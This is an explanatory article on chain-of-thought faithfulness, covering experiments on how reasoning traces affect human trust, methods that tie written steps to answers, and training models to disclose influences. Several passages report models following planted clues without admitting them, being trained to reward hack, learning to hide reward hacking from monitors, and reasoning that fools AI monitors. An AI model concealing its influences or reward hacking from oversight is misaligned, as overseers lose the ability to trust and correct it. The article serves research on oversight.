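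Nobody has a settled explanation for the change. In the March tests, reinforcement learning reduced one small open model's control by more than a factor of ten, but Astra's control increased during such training. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, and it doesn't attribute the increase to the new architecture. In an online discussion of the work by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, one of the researchers behind the March tests suggested that direct pressure might explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unusually high control, but called this a hypothesis. Finding the cause would require training models that differ in one respect at a time, which people who observe a finished model can't do.

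### Whether summaries preserve the raw trace

There is little evidence on how much information reasoning summaries lose, because measuring the loss requires the raw trace, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold. Even official evaluators don't always get the raw trace. Apollo could read Astra's chain of thought for two of its three days of testing but couldn't read Sol's, so it had to use GPT-5.5 for comparison.

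The o3-mini example shows that a summary can retain an admission that contradicts the answer, but not how often other summaries drop such admissions, because readers see only the ones that were kept. A company could measure this loss without releasing any raw traces by running traces in which the model credits a planted hint through its usual summarizer and counting how many of the summaries still credit the hint. Without that figure, a reader who finds no mention of an influence in a summary can't tell whether the model left it out or the summarizer did.

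## Studies of readers: how visible reasoning affects trust

People who read a chain of thought usually want to know whether to accept the answer. Tests of faithfulness don't show how the text affects that decision, because they measure the model's behavior and not the reader's. Readers may get no help from a faithful trace if they can't follow it, and they may become wary if they spot an obvious mistake in an unfaithful one. To measure the effect, researchers have to take answers they know are right or wrong, show them to people with different versions of the reasoning, and record which answers people accept.

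### One set of answers, five displays

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), from the Arizona State group that trained models on mismatched maze traces, ran an experiment of this kind with raw traces in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each of them eight math, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They wanted people who could follow an explanation of such a problem but couldn't solve it. DeepSeek-R1 had already answered the problems, and each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones. Participants received $3, plus 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

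The researchers assigned about 25 people at random to each of five displays:

1. R1's answer alone.
2. The answer with R1's raw trace.
3. The answer with a reasoning summary that GPT-4o mini wrote from the trace.
4. The answer with an after-the-fact explanation of why it was correct.
5. The answer with one short text arguing that it was correct and another arguing that it was not.

Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the texts for the last two displays. It received only the problem and R1's answer.

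One problem was to evaluate the integral of *x*² cos *x* / (1 + *e*ˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. R1's answer, π²/4 − 2, was correct. In its raw trace, R1 used a symmetry argument to remove the *e*ˣ, checked whether the argument was valid, and checked it again after reaching the answer. The text arguing against the answer listed only mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, and none that R1 had made. Even this may help a reader, since weak objections suggest that the answer is correct.

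| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| After-the-fact explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| For and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy, so nobody did well. Palod and colleagues conclude that raw traces and after-the-fact explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether those are right or wrong. For the raw trace, this conclusion is too strong. People who saw it accepted nearly 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and about the same share of the wrong ones. If the trace had only made people more willing to accept answers, both shares would have risen. The conclusion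 fits the after-the-fact explanation a little better, but most of the increase in acceptance there was also for right answers.

The share of wrong answers accepted can also be worked out from accuracy and recall, which is the share of right answers accepted. Because half of the answers were wrong,

wrong answers accepted = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy.

The recall figures that the paper lists separately give acceptance rates for wrong answers of about 53% with the answer alone, 55% with the raw trace and 47% with arguments on both sides. These rates differ slightly from the table because the paper reports two values for what should be the same quantity, such as 75.0% and 76.0% for right answers accepted with the trace. In both sets of figures, the trace changed the acceptance of wrong answers by at most two percentage points.

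The researchers' main measure, false trust, is the share of *accepted* answers that were wrong. They write that only the arguments for and against reduced it below the level for the answer alone while maintaining accuracy, but in their results all four kinds of text did so. False trust was 47.3% with the answer alone, 41.9% with the raw trace and 40.9% with both sets of arguments.

### How much the experiment can establish

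Each percentage for right or wrong answers comes from only 96 or 100 judgments. A simple calculation from those counts suggests that, compared with the answer alone, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by between 2 and 28 points (95% range). For wrong answers, the range runs from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise. The true ranges are probably wider because each person made several judgments. The experiment therefore found no sign that raw traces increase over-reliance, but it could easily have missed a substantial increase.

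The paper's significance tests compare each display only with the arguments for and against, never the raw trace with the answer alone. Of twelve tests on accuracy and acceptance, two gave a *p*-value below 0.05. People judged more accurately with the arguments for and against than with the answer alone (*p* = 0.032), and they accepted more wrong answers with an after-the-fact explanation than with the arguments for and against (*p* = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for running twelve tests. For both comparisons, simpler estimates in the same appendix have ranges that include zero difference.

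There was no clear difference between the raw trace and the two-sided display in accuracy (*p* = 0.93) or in wrong answers accepted (*p* = 0.14). Showing both sides is promising, but this experiment doesn't establish that it works better than showing the trace.

Every participant saw the same four problems, plus four that the researchers drew at random from a larger pool. The shared problems should have allowed a clean comparison between displays, but the paper reports only totals across all eight. With so few shared problems, one wrong trace with an obvious mistake, or one that read unusually well, could shift the totals noticeably, so results for individual problems would have helped.

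The balance of right and wrong answers also matters. Palod and colleagues deliberately made half of the answers wrong, because people who accept everything look perceptive when the model is nearly always right. Suppose instead that the model is right nine times out of ten and that people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. Their judgments would then be correct this often:

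- Answer alone: 0.9 × 60.4% + 0.1 × 45.8% = 59%
- Raw trace: 0.9 × 75.0% + 0.1 × 46.0% = 72%
- For and against: 0.9 × 67.7% + 0.1 × 53.1% = 66%

Someone who accepted every answer would score 90%. These figures are not forecasts, because people would probably trust the model more if they noticed how good it was. But they show that the better display depends on how often the model is wrong and how serious its errors are. The arguments on both sides make most sense where errors are common or serious.

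Before seeing R1's answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. When they said they could not, the situation the study was designed for, their accuracy was 58.9% with the raw trace, 56.7% with both sets of arguments and 46.7% with the answer alone. When they said they knew the answer at once, they did worse with the trace (63.6%) than without any text (80.0%). A trace may help people who have no answer of their own and distract those who do, but the subgroups are too small to establish this.

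### The text that seemed to explain the most

After each problem, participants who had seen some text said whether it helped them understand how the model had reached its answer.

| Text | Found it helpful | What the writer of the text had seen |
|---|---|---|
| After-the-fact explanation | 83.0% | The problem and the answer |
| For and against | 72.4% | The problem and the answer |
| Reasoning summary | 64.0% | The raw trace |
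| Raw trace | 56.5% | (R1's own text) |

DeepSeek V3 had no information about how R1 reached its answers, so its explanations could match R1's process only by coincidence. Participants still found them the most helpful for understanding that process. This is the study's clearest result, and it illustrates the difference between plausible and faithful text. Participants rated the after-the-fact explanations higher than the two-sided display and the raw traces lower than it (*p* < 0.001 for both).

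Participants may have judged how well the text explained the mathematics instead of answering the question on the screen. A raw trace on a hard integral is long and repetitive, and a neat explanation is easier to follow. Someone who understands the solution after reading it may say yes without considering whether R1 had solved the problem that way. Either way, a company that chose its display by asking users what helped would pick the text with the weakest connection to the model's reasoning.

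People who found a raw trace helpful accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% for those who did not. Those who found it helpful also judged answers less accurately, at 55.8% against 66.7%. Palod and colleagues infer that more convincing explanations make people worse at detecting errors. But people's judgments of the answer could also have affected their ratings of the trace. They judged the answer first, and someone who has just rejected an answer is unlikely to call its reasoning helpful.

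### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Unlike the experiment on raw traces, a larger one found an increase in over-reliance. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people to answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's replies with ChatGPT and Perplexity. They varied whether the answer was right, whether the reply explained it, and whether the reply linked to sources. Each participant saw different kinds of replies.

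Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong answers. Either one made participants more confident in their final answer and less inclined to ask a follow-up question.

Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean supporting detail for the answer, and state that they make no assumption about whether it describes how the model got there. Their results therefore apply most directly to ordinary replies and after-the-fact explanations, and extending them to raw traces is an inference. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because a range of 14 points either way is wide enough to include an effect like the one Kim and colleagues found.

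Of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, three contained contradictions. Participants relied on those wrong answers less than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or no explanation. The contradictions had arisen naturally in the models' replies, so the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways. But the result is plausible, because people can notice a contradiction even when they can't check the facts. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and participants took contradictions as a sign that it was unreliable.

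A contradiction in the reasoning does not always mean the answer is wrong. For instance, the slip with the 16 in the triangle problem would make a careful reader doubt the perimeter, even though it is correct.

Readers can also benefit from being told directly what is wrong with an answer. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), Łajewska and Balog had 21 crowd workers compare a good answer with a poorer one and say which they trusted more. The workers then saw the same pair with truthful notes, for example that one answer had no traceable source or covered only one aspect of the topic. They preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and 165 with them. Six workers did more than half of the comparisons, and everyone saw the notes on a second look, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The notes also differ from a chain of thought because the researchers knew each answer's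 weakness and made sure the note disclosed it.

### Errors that readers miss

People find some flaws in reasoning much more easily than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one case each: a picture and a description of a social situation, a model's reasoning about it, and a verdict that the behavior was acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers started with reasoning they had checked for errors, left some of it intact, and altered the rest by removing an important step, introducing a contradiction or adding an invented detail.

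| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

15.5% of people reported an error where there was none, so the missing step raised the share who reported an error by only about 24 percentage points. Park and colleagues also examined unaltered reasoning from six models and found that missing steps were the most common type of error.

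This matters for unfaithful text because models in hint tests most often leave out a cause. Readers in ordinary use are likely to do even worse than these participants, who could see the picture the argument was about and were asked whether the argument contained an error. Someone reading a real trace isn't asked to look for errors. If the omitted cause is a tendency to answer No, or a clue in a part of the prompt that the reader can't see, the reader has no sign that anything is missing.

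The researchers also varied the tone, using words such as "definitely" and "obvious" in some versions and "likely" or "possibly" in others. A confident tone made people less likely to report an error but had almost no effect on agreement or trust. According to the paper's statistical model, if two thirds of readers would report an error when the wording is neutral, about 55% would when it is confident. The estimate covers both sound and flawed reasoning, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms.

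Agreement and trust were closely correlated (*r* = 0.82), and people who agreed more reported fewer errors. Park and colleagues interpret this as people scrutinizing the reasoning less when they already share the model's view. That probably happens, but noticing an error is also a good reason to agree less, and the two explanations can't be separated with only one judgment per person. Moral questions are also a special case because readers have their own opinions and often can't prove the verdict wrong. They have less room for opinion about a wrong perimeter, which they can check by calculation.

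Readers may misunderstand how the steps relate even when there is no error to find. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy and colleagues tested this by asking people which earlier step had influenced a given later step. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Some of the difficulty comes from the paper's strict definition of influence, which counts only direct links between steps. The score still shows that readers cannot tell from the meaning of the sentences how the model depends on its own text, and AI judges had similar trouble identifying the steps that mattered. Reasoning text can also mislead AI systems that review other models. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that such monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone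 wrong.

### Why visible reasoning might persuade

Length is one possible reason. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people who read a model's default explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the answers were no more accurate. If the same is true of raw traces, which can run to thousands of words, a long trace would make an answer seem more reliable than it is. The experiment with five displays offers little support for this. People accepted 64.5% of all answers when shown the full trace and 58.5% when shown its summary, a difference that could be due to chance. They accepted 66.0% when shown an after-the-fact explanation of at most 250 words.

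Another possible reason is visible effort. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) had people use a simulated travel website. When the site displayed its work as it searched, people could prefer it to a site that returned identical results at once. A chain of thought that scrolls down the screen also looks like work in progress, and readers may give the answer credit for it. Applying the finding to reasoning traces is an inference, because Buell and Norton measured how much people valued a service, and a person can appreciate the effort behind an answer without believing it. A direct test would show two groups the same answer and finished trace, with the text appearing gradually for one group and all at once for the other.

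The mere presence of an explanation may also be enough to raise trust. People comply more readily with a request that comes with a reason, even an empty one. Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect in software that recommends meals. Thirty people in three groups received recommendations with no explanation, an explanation that conveyed no information, or a real explanation. Participants reported similar levels of trust with the empty and real explanations, but the study was too small to show that the levels were equal.

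Applying this result to chains of thought also assumes that readers skim a trace and react more to its presence than to its content. That can't be entirely true, because people did respond when the text contradicted itself. It is more likely to hold for traces that are too long or too technical to read closely.

Palod and colleagues offer two further explanations that they did not test. A trace resembles the way a human expert talks through a problem, so readers may assume that the answer deserves as much trust as an expert's. Developers also train models to satisfy users, so the models' after-the-fact explanations may be satisfying whether or not the answer is right. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people often judge an explanation by its fluency instead of working through it.

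### Saying less trust and acting the same

People's stated trust can differ from how they act. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that breaks a model's answer about scientific papers into claims, shows which claims the papers support, and marks what the answer left out. Twenty-six scientists edited model-written text, once with this interface and once with ordinary citations.

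The scientists reported significantly less trust in the model after using the new interface. But the amount of text they changed, the study's measure of reliance, did not differ significantly. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to the effort of rewriting under time pressure. With 26 participants, the study may also have been too small to detect a modest change in behavior, and a scientist who checks a claim and finds it sound has no reason to edit it. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a display by questionnaires alone. A warning that chains of thought may be unfaithful could lower the trust people report without changing which answers they accept.

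### Researchers who rely on the text

Professional researchers also treat chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers from a window between April 2024 and June 2025 that mentioned chains of thought in their abstracts and ran to at least eight pages. They sorted the papers into five levels:

- *No claim*: the paper says nothing about interpretability.
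- *Rhetorical*: it mentions interpretability only in passing, for instance as an adjective in the abstract.
- *Presentational*: it offers the chain of thought to people as an explanation, but its main results don't rest on that.
- *Methodological*: its method treats the text as an account of the model's internal computation, for example by reading it to diagnose the model's errors.
- *Safety or deployment*: it relies on the text for human oversight, for detecting deception, or for a claim that a system is safe to use.

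The last two levels contained 18.6% and 3.1% of the papers. In total, 217 papers, or 21.7%, had central claims that depended on the text in this way. The share was 40% for papers on medical AI and 38% for papers on autonomous systems, but there were only 35 and 37 papers in these groups. For law and finance, it was three of 13 papers.

A language model, GPT-4o, assigned the levels from excerpts such as the abstract rather than from whole papers. It could therefore have missed a test of faithfulness or a caveat elsewhere in a paper, or mistaken promotional wording in an abstract for a claim that the method depends on. Distinguishing the presentational level from the methodological level requires judgment about how a paper's argument works, and the headline figure depends on where GPT-4o drew that boundary.

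Barez and colleagues write that the pipelines and safety arguments in these papers would not hold if the chain of thought were unfaithful, but this is too strong for some of the papers. A researcher who reads the chain of thought to find errors can succeed even if it is incomplete. METR's detector, for example, identified the use of clues that the chain of thought never mentioned. The survey is stronger evidence that many researchers rely on the chain of thought than that their results are wrong. It also ends in mid-2025, so it can't show whether later evidence of unfaithfulness has changed how they use the chain of thought.

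### What users do in real conversations

Participants in experiments are asked to judge an answer, but people using a model in ordinary life usually are not. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied what users wrote after receiving an answer in 489,283 exchanges from two public collections. One contains conversations people shared from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and the other ChatGPT conversations users agreed to donate.

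About three quarters of exchanges qualified, meaning that the assistant had made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's next message engaged with it. For example, suppose the assistant cites an official notice and says that applications close on Friday. A user who asks where that date appears in the notice is *checking*, one who replies that the date in the notice is Monday is *challenging*, and one who moves on to ask about the form is *accepting*.

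Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the qualifying answers, but the rate varied widely between conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. Of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, 14.0% fell into that group, compared with 5.2% of those that began with a writing task.

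The 28.7% figure covers only answers that users replied to, so it excludes people who took the answer and left, as well as those who gave up on the assistant. A user who looks up the notice, finds the date correct and carries on counts as accepting, so the remaining 71.3% does not measure blind trust. A language model sorted the replies, and one person reviewed samples of those it had labeled as checking or challenging. The reviewer agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed.

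After exported answers that included reasoning text, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was about 28% higher than after other answers, with topic, model and answer length held constant. The same comparison for checking was too imprecise to show a difference. These records therefore give no sign that visible reasoning discourages people from questioning answers, although the comparison can't establish cause. Users may have switched reasoning on for harder problems, where they had more to dispute, and the records don't show whether they opened or read the text.

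The two collections also differed in how users questioned answers that came with reasoning text. Users tended to challenge these answers in the shared conversations and to check them in the donated ones. The collections have different models and users and store the text differently, and any of these could explain the result. Biswas and Lin warn against summarizing the relationship in a single number.

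The records also contain few links to sources, which helped people reject wrong answers in the experiment with Theta. Only 1.33% of the qualifying answers included a web address, while 31.9% contained phrases that invoke research, experts or reports. A small check suggested that about a third of these phrases had been flagged in error, which would lower the 31.9% to roughly 21%. Some links may have appeared on the user's screen but been lost in the export. In Perplexity's conversations, for instance, about 40% of the replies that appeared to cite something had no source left in the file.

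## Methods that tie the written steps to the answer

Readers usually can't tell from a chain of thought whether the answer depended on it, so some researchers have changed how systems produce answers. One method uses ordinary software to compute the answer from the written steps. Another has the model answer parts of a question separately, so that a suggestion in the prompt doesn't influence those answers. A third trains the model to report what influenced it. Each method covers only part of the process that leads from the question to the answer.

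### Letting software compute the answer

A model could answer the triangle problem by writing a short program:

```
a = 5                       # first leg, in cm
b = 12                      # second leg, in cm
c = (a**2 + b**2) ** 0.5    # hypotenuse
print(a + b + c)            # perimeter
```

A Python interpreter runs the program and prints 30.0. Because the interpreter gives the answer, the model can't write sound steps and then copy 32 from the prompt. If someone changes the first line to `a = 9`, the program prints 36.0, regardless of what the model learned about triangles in training.

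The interpreter doesn't check whether the program matches the question. If the user had said that the 12 cm side was the hypotenuse, the perimeter would be about 27.9 cm, but the same program would still print 30.0. Running the program also doesn't show why the model wrote it. A model that remembers the answer could write `print(30)`, and one that follows a false hint could write `print(32)`. Those are easy to spot, but in a long program a number chosen to reach a suggested answer could look like an ordinary assumption.

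Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) built an early system of this kind in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They prompted Codex, an OpenAI model since withdrawn, to split each question into subquestions, written as English comments, and to write code for each one. A separate solver then ran the code to get the answer. The system was more accurate than ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten question sets.

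| Questions | Ordinary chain of thought | Code run by a solver |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 63.3% | 72.3% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 42.1% | 47.2% |
| Date Understanding | 59.9% | 81.6% |
| CLUTRR (family relationships) | 48.5% | 58.9% |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 72.5% | 63.0% |

When Codex had to predict the result of its own code instead of having a solver run it, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 points, so the solver was computing answers that Codex could not. Results on StrategyQA were poor, partly because Codex made syntax errors in Datalog, a logic language that was probably rare in its training data.

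A solver may also guarantee little on general-knowledge questions. To find out whether a pear would sink in water, the model writes down the density of each from memory, and the solver compares the two numbers. If the model already leans toward No, it could supply a density that fits, much as Arcuschin and colleagues suspect of some answers to their paired questions. Human raters judged only two thirds of the chains behind correct StrategyQA answers to be fully correct. One chain reached the right answer about Karachi and Alexander the Great from the claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

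Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that how the model turns a question into code remains opaque. In their main experiments, nothing forced the English comments to match the code. The guarantee therefore covers only the code, although a user without programming experience would read the comments instead.

*Logic-LM* (2023) describes a similar system for logic problems and states that its reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition concerns correctness rather than faithfulness. If the model misstates the problem, the answer will probably be wrong, but the formal version still shows what the solver worked from.

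### Why a checked proof can be trusted

A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms or earlier results. It tests the claim regardless of how the model reached it.

A model that simply remembers that the hypotenuse is 13 can still write a proof: 13 is positive, its square is 169, 5² + 12² is also 169, and only one positive number has that square. The perimeter is therefore 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. The proof's validity depends only on its steps, so the checker would accept the same proof from a mathematician or from a model that had worked backward from a hint. A reader can trust the result without trusting the writer.

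The reader still has to trust the checker and make sure the formal statement matches the question. For example, a correct proof about a triangle with legs of 5 and 12 doesn't answer a question about a triangle with a hypotenuse of 12.

Many decisions can't be proved correct the way a theorem can, so it matters whether the model's account of how it reached them is faithful. If a model recommends rejecting a job applicant, no checker can confirm that the recommendation is right, and the employer needs to know whether the applicant's name affected it.

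### When the model applies its own checklist

In some systems, the model fills in a checklist or scoring sheet and then makes the decision itself. Developers like this design because a person should be able to correct one item and see the decision change. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested twelve open-weight models to see whether the decision does change after such a correction.

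They chose tasks in which a fixed rule determines the decision from what the model has written. In one, the model marks statements about a chemistry student's answer as true or false, and the marks determine the score. The researchers altered some marks, gave the model the altered sheet and asked for the score again. These are averages of the published results for all twelve models:

| Task | What the model writes first | Decision matched it | Decision matched it both before and after the edit |
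|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Marks on a scoring sheet | 63% | 46% |
| Checking claims | Answers to yes-or-no questions | 70% | 46% |
| Checking statements against a table | A database query | 29% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | The value of each variable at each step | 46% | 23% |

Models often failed to apply the rule even to their own unedited work. Part of the reason is that working out the result of a database query without running it is hard, but difficulty doesn't explain the last row as well. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its own unedited record of the variables 74% of the time, but it matched the record both before and after the edit only 16% of the time. The program was still in the prompt, so the model could have recalculated the output and ignored the altered values. As with the errors that Jia and Mu inserted into easy arithmetic, ignoring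 the altered values doesn't show that the model had ignored its original steps.

Models generally followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This is a drawback for a doctor or teacher, who would edit to correct mistakes. The direction of the edit may not fully explain the difference, though, because corrections were only possible where the model had made a mistake, and those cases were probably harder.

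The researchers then had models pass the checklist or query to a tool that applied the rule. In most cases, the gap between the two percentages fell below three points. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives inconsistent starting points. For Qwen3-8B on checking claims, for example, it gives gaps of both 41 and 63 points. With the tool, a model only has to copy the checklist correctly, so the result shows that the whole system responds to an edit. That is enough for the doctor, but it doesn't show that the model has come to rely on the checklist in its own reasoning.

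Instructions helped much less. When the prompt told Qwen3-8B to treat the written structure as the ultimate truth, the share of cases where its answer matched the structure both before and after an edit rose from 52% to 63% on grading but fell from 31% to 21% on checking claims. Training the model to prefer responses that followed an edit raised the share on grading to 73%. The same training raised accuracy on checking claims from 63% to 92% but left the share there at 29%, so a model can become much more accurate without following corrections any better.

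### Answering the parts separately

Software can't run a step that calls for judgment, but a system can shield that step from some influences. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues had a model split each question into subquestions and answer each one in a new conversation that didn't include the original question.

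Suppose the triangle prompt contains the false sum 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. The new conversation contains only the question of the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12, so the false sum can't affect that step. But the model has the whole prompt in context when it writes the subquestions and when it combines the results, so the false sum could still influence the subquestions, or the model could copy 32 when combining the results.

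The researchers compared this method with an ordinary chain of thought and with subquestions answered in a single conversation. They used a model related to Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In the last two columns, higher scores mean that the answer depended more on the text.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy lost when the prompt contained a bias | Score, text cut | Score, mistake added |
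|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 86.0% | 11.3 points | 10.8 | 9.6 |
| Subquestions in one conversation | 85.6% | 16.0 points | 11.7 | 28.7 |
| Subquestions in separate conversations | 81.8% | 3.6 points | 20.5 | 33.6 |

Splitting the question within one conversation made the answer more sensitive to mistakes in the text, but it made the bias slightly more harmful. The separate conversations therefore protected the model from the bias, but they lowered its accuracy compared with an ordinary chain of thought. The model scored 79.7% with worked examples and no written reasoning, and the separate method kept only a third of the gain that an ordinary chain of thought added to that score. A current model might lose less accuracy.

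These measures show that the answers depended more on the text and less on the bias. They don't test whether the text mentions any influence the bias still had.

### Training models to disclose influences

Reinforcement learning on final answers raised disclosure only modestly before it leveled off in the study by Chen and colleagues. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained for disclosure directly, in four steps:

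1. Give Llama 3.1 8B exam questions with a clue that points to a wrong option, and find the answers that follow the clue without admitting it.
2. Take the reasoning that Llama wrote for the same question without the clue, and have Claude Sonnet 4 edit it to say that the clue changed the answer.
3. Train Llama on the edited reasoning, using two types of clue.
4. Use reinforcement learning to reward Llama for choosing the wrong options that clues suggest, using seven types of clue.

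In the last step, the researchers deliberately taught the model to reward hack, to see whether it would admit to it. For comparison, they trained one version of the model to ignore clues and gave another no training before the reinforcement learning. The table covers the five types of clue that did not appear in step 3.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Clue use disclosed, before | Clue use disclosed, after | Answers with undisclosed clue use, after |
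|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| To ignore clues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| To disclose clues | 43% | 94% | 6% |

All three versions ended up following the clue in at least 99% of their answers. Training for disclosure greatly increased what a reader could learn from the text, but it did not stop the model from following the clue. Training the model to ignore clues initially reduced their use from 10% to 2.5%, but reinforcement learning then reversed this reduction.

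The 94% is weak evidence that the model can report on its own reasoning. By then it was using the clue almost every time, so a model that mentioned a clue in every reply, without any information about its own reasoning, would score 100%. A better test is whether the model mentions clues that changed its answer and leaves out those that did not. Turpin and colleagues measured this with balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. The model scored 68% before reinforcement learning, reached 77% partway through, and fell to 57% as it began to mention the clue nearly every time. Its admissions also became less informative. Early on, the model often named both the option the clue pointed to and the option its analysis supported, but later it mostly just noted that there was a hint.

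The training did carry over to clues that the model had not learned to admit, which suggests that it had not just memorized admissions. In another run, the researchers left three types of clue out of the reinforcement learning. The model still came to follow them more often, but it did so without disclosure in 15% of answers, compared with 63% without the disclosure training. However, the clues all resembled one another and were simple enough to follow without written steps. Turpin and colleagues warn that, for more complex exploits, training a model to write about reward hacking might lead it to explore exploits it would not otherwise have found.

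Liu and colleagues instead train models to make each step depend on the earlier steps that logically support it. They report that their fine-tuning improves this dependence without lowering accuracy. The method doesn't teach a model to mention an influence outside the text.

Penalizing unwanted content in reasoning text can remove the content without removing the behavior. Turpin and colleagues advise against training a model on the verdicts of a monitor that reads its reasoning. They suggest using admissions in the reasoning to find and fix flaws in the reward, or to discard individual answers. They cite experiments by Baker and colleagues in which models learned to hide their reward hacking. Developers can also avoid putting training pressure on the reasoning by hiding it from the automated graders that score the model's work. OpenAI believes it largely avoided such pressure with GPT-6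 Astra.

### What a reader can check

Someone who only uses a model can't retrain it or read its activations, but can still catch some failures. Silent corrections are visible in the text. According to Barez and colleagues, detecting the influence of a biased prompt requires a second prompt with the bias changed or removed.

A user who asks a question and its reverse only once each can miss a contradiction. At the rates Gemini 2.5 Flash showed on the two river questions, the user would get contradictory answers in about 63% of attempts. Asking both questions a few times makes a miss less likely.

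Asking again works best in a new conversation, because the model's earlier reply can influence the new one. A user who suspects that their own opinion swayed the answer can leave that opinion out the second time. Asking the model how it reached its answer only produces an after-the-fact explanation, so it is not a substitute for asking the question again.

| Check | What it establishes about correctness | What it establishes about faithfulness |
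|---|---|---|
| Check a step, for example by recalculating 25 + 144 | An error is a reason to doubt the answer, which may still be right. If the steps form a complete argument and all of them hold, the answer is right. | An error that disappears without comment shows that the text leaves something out. Correct steps don't show that the model used them. |
| Run the model's program | The output is right if the program states the question correctly and has no errors. | The program shows how the software got the output. It doesn't show why the model wrote that program, or where an answer came from if the model stated it without running the code. |
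| Reverse the question | Two contradictory answers can't both be right. Two consistent answers can both be wrong. | A change of argument between the two replies suggests an unstated influence, though unreliable recall can also cause contradictions. Consistency doesn't rule out an influence. |
| Ask again in a new conversation, without the suspected influence | A different answer shows that at least one reply is wrong, if the question has one right answer. The same answer is weak support, because a model can repeat an error. | If the answer changes repeatedly when one detail is missing, that detail affected it. Reasoning that never mentioned the detail left out a cause. |
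| Consult a tool log or the cited source | The source can confirm or refute a quoted fact, and the log can confirm a test result. | A log can expose an invented action. It can't show that a real action influenced the answer. |
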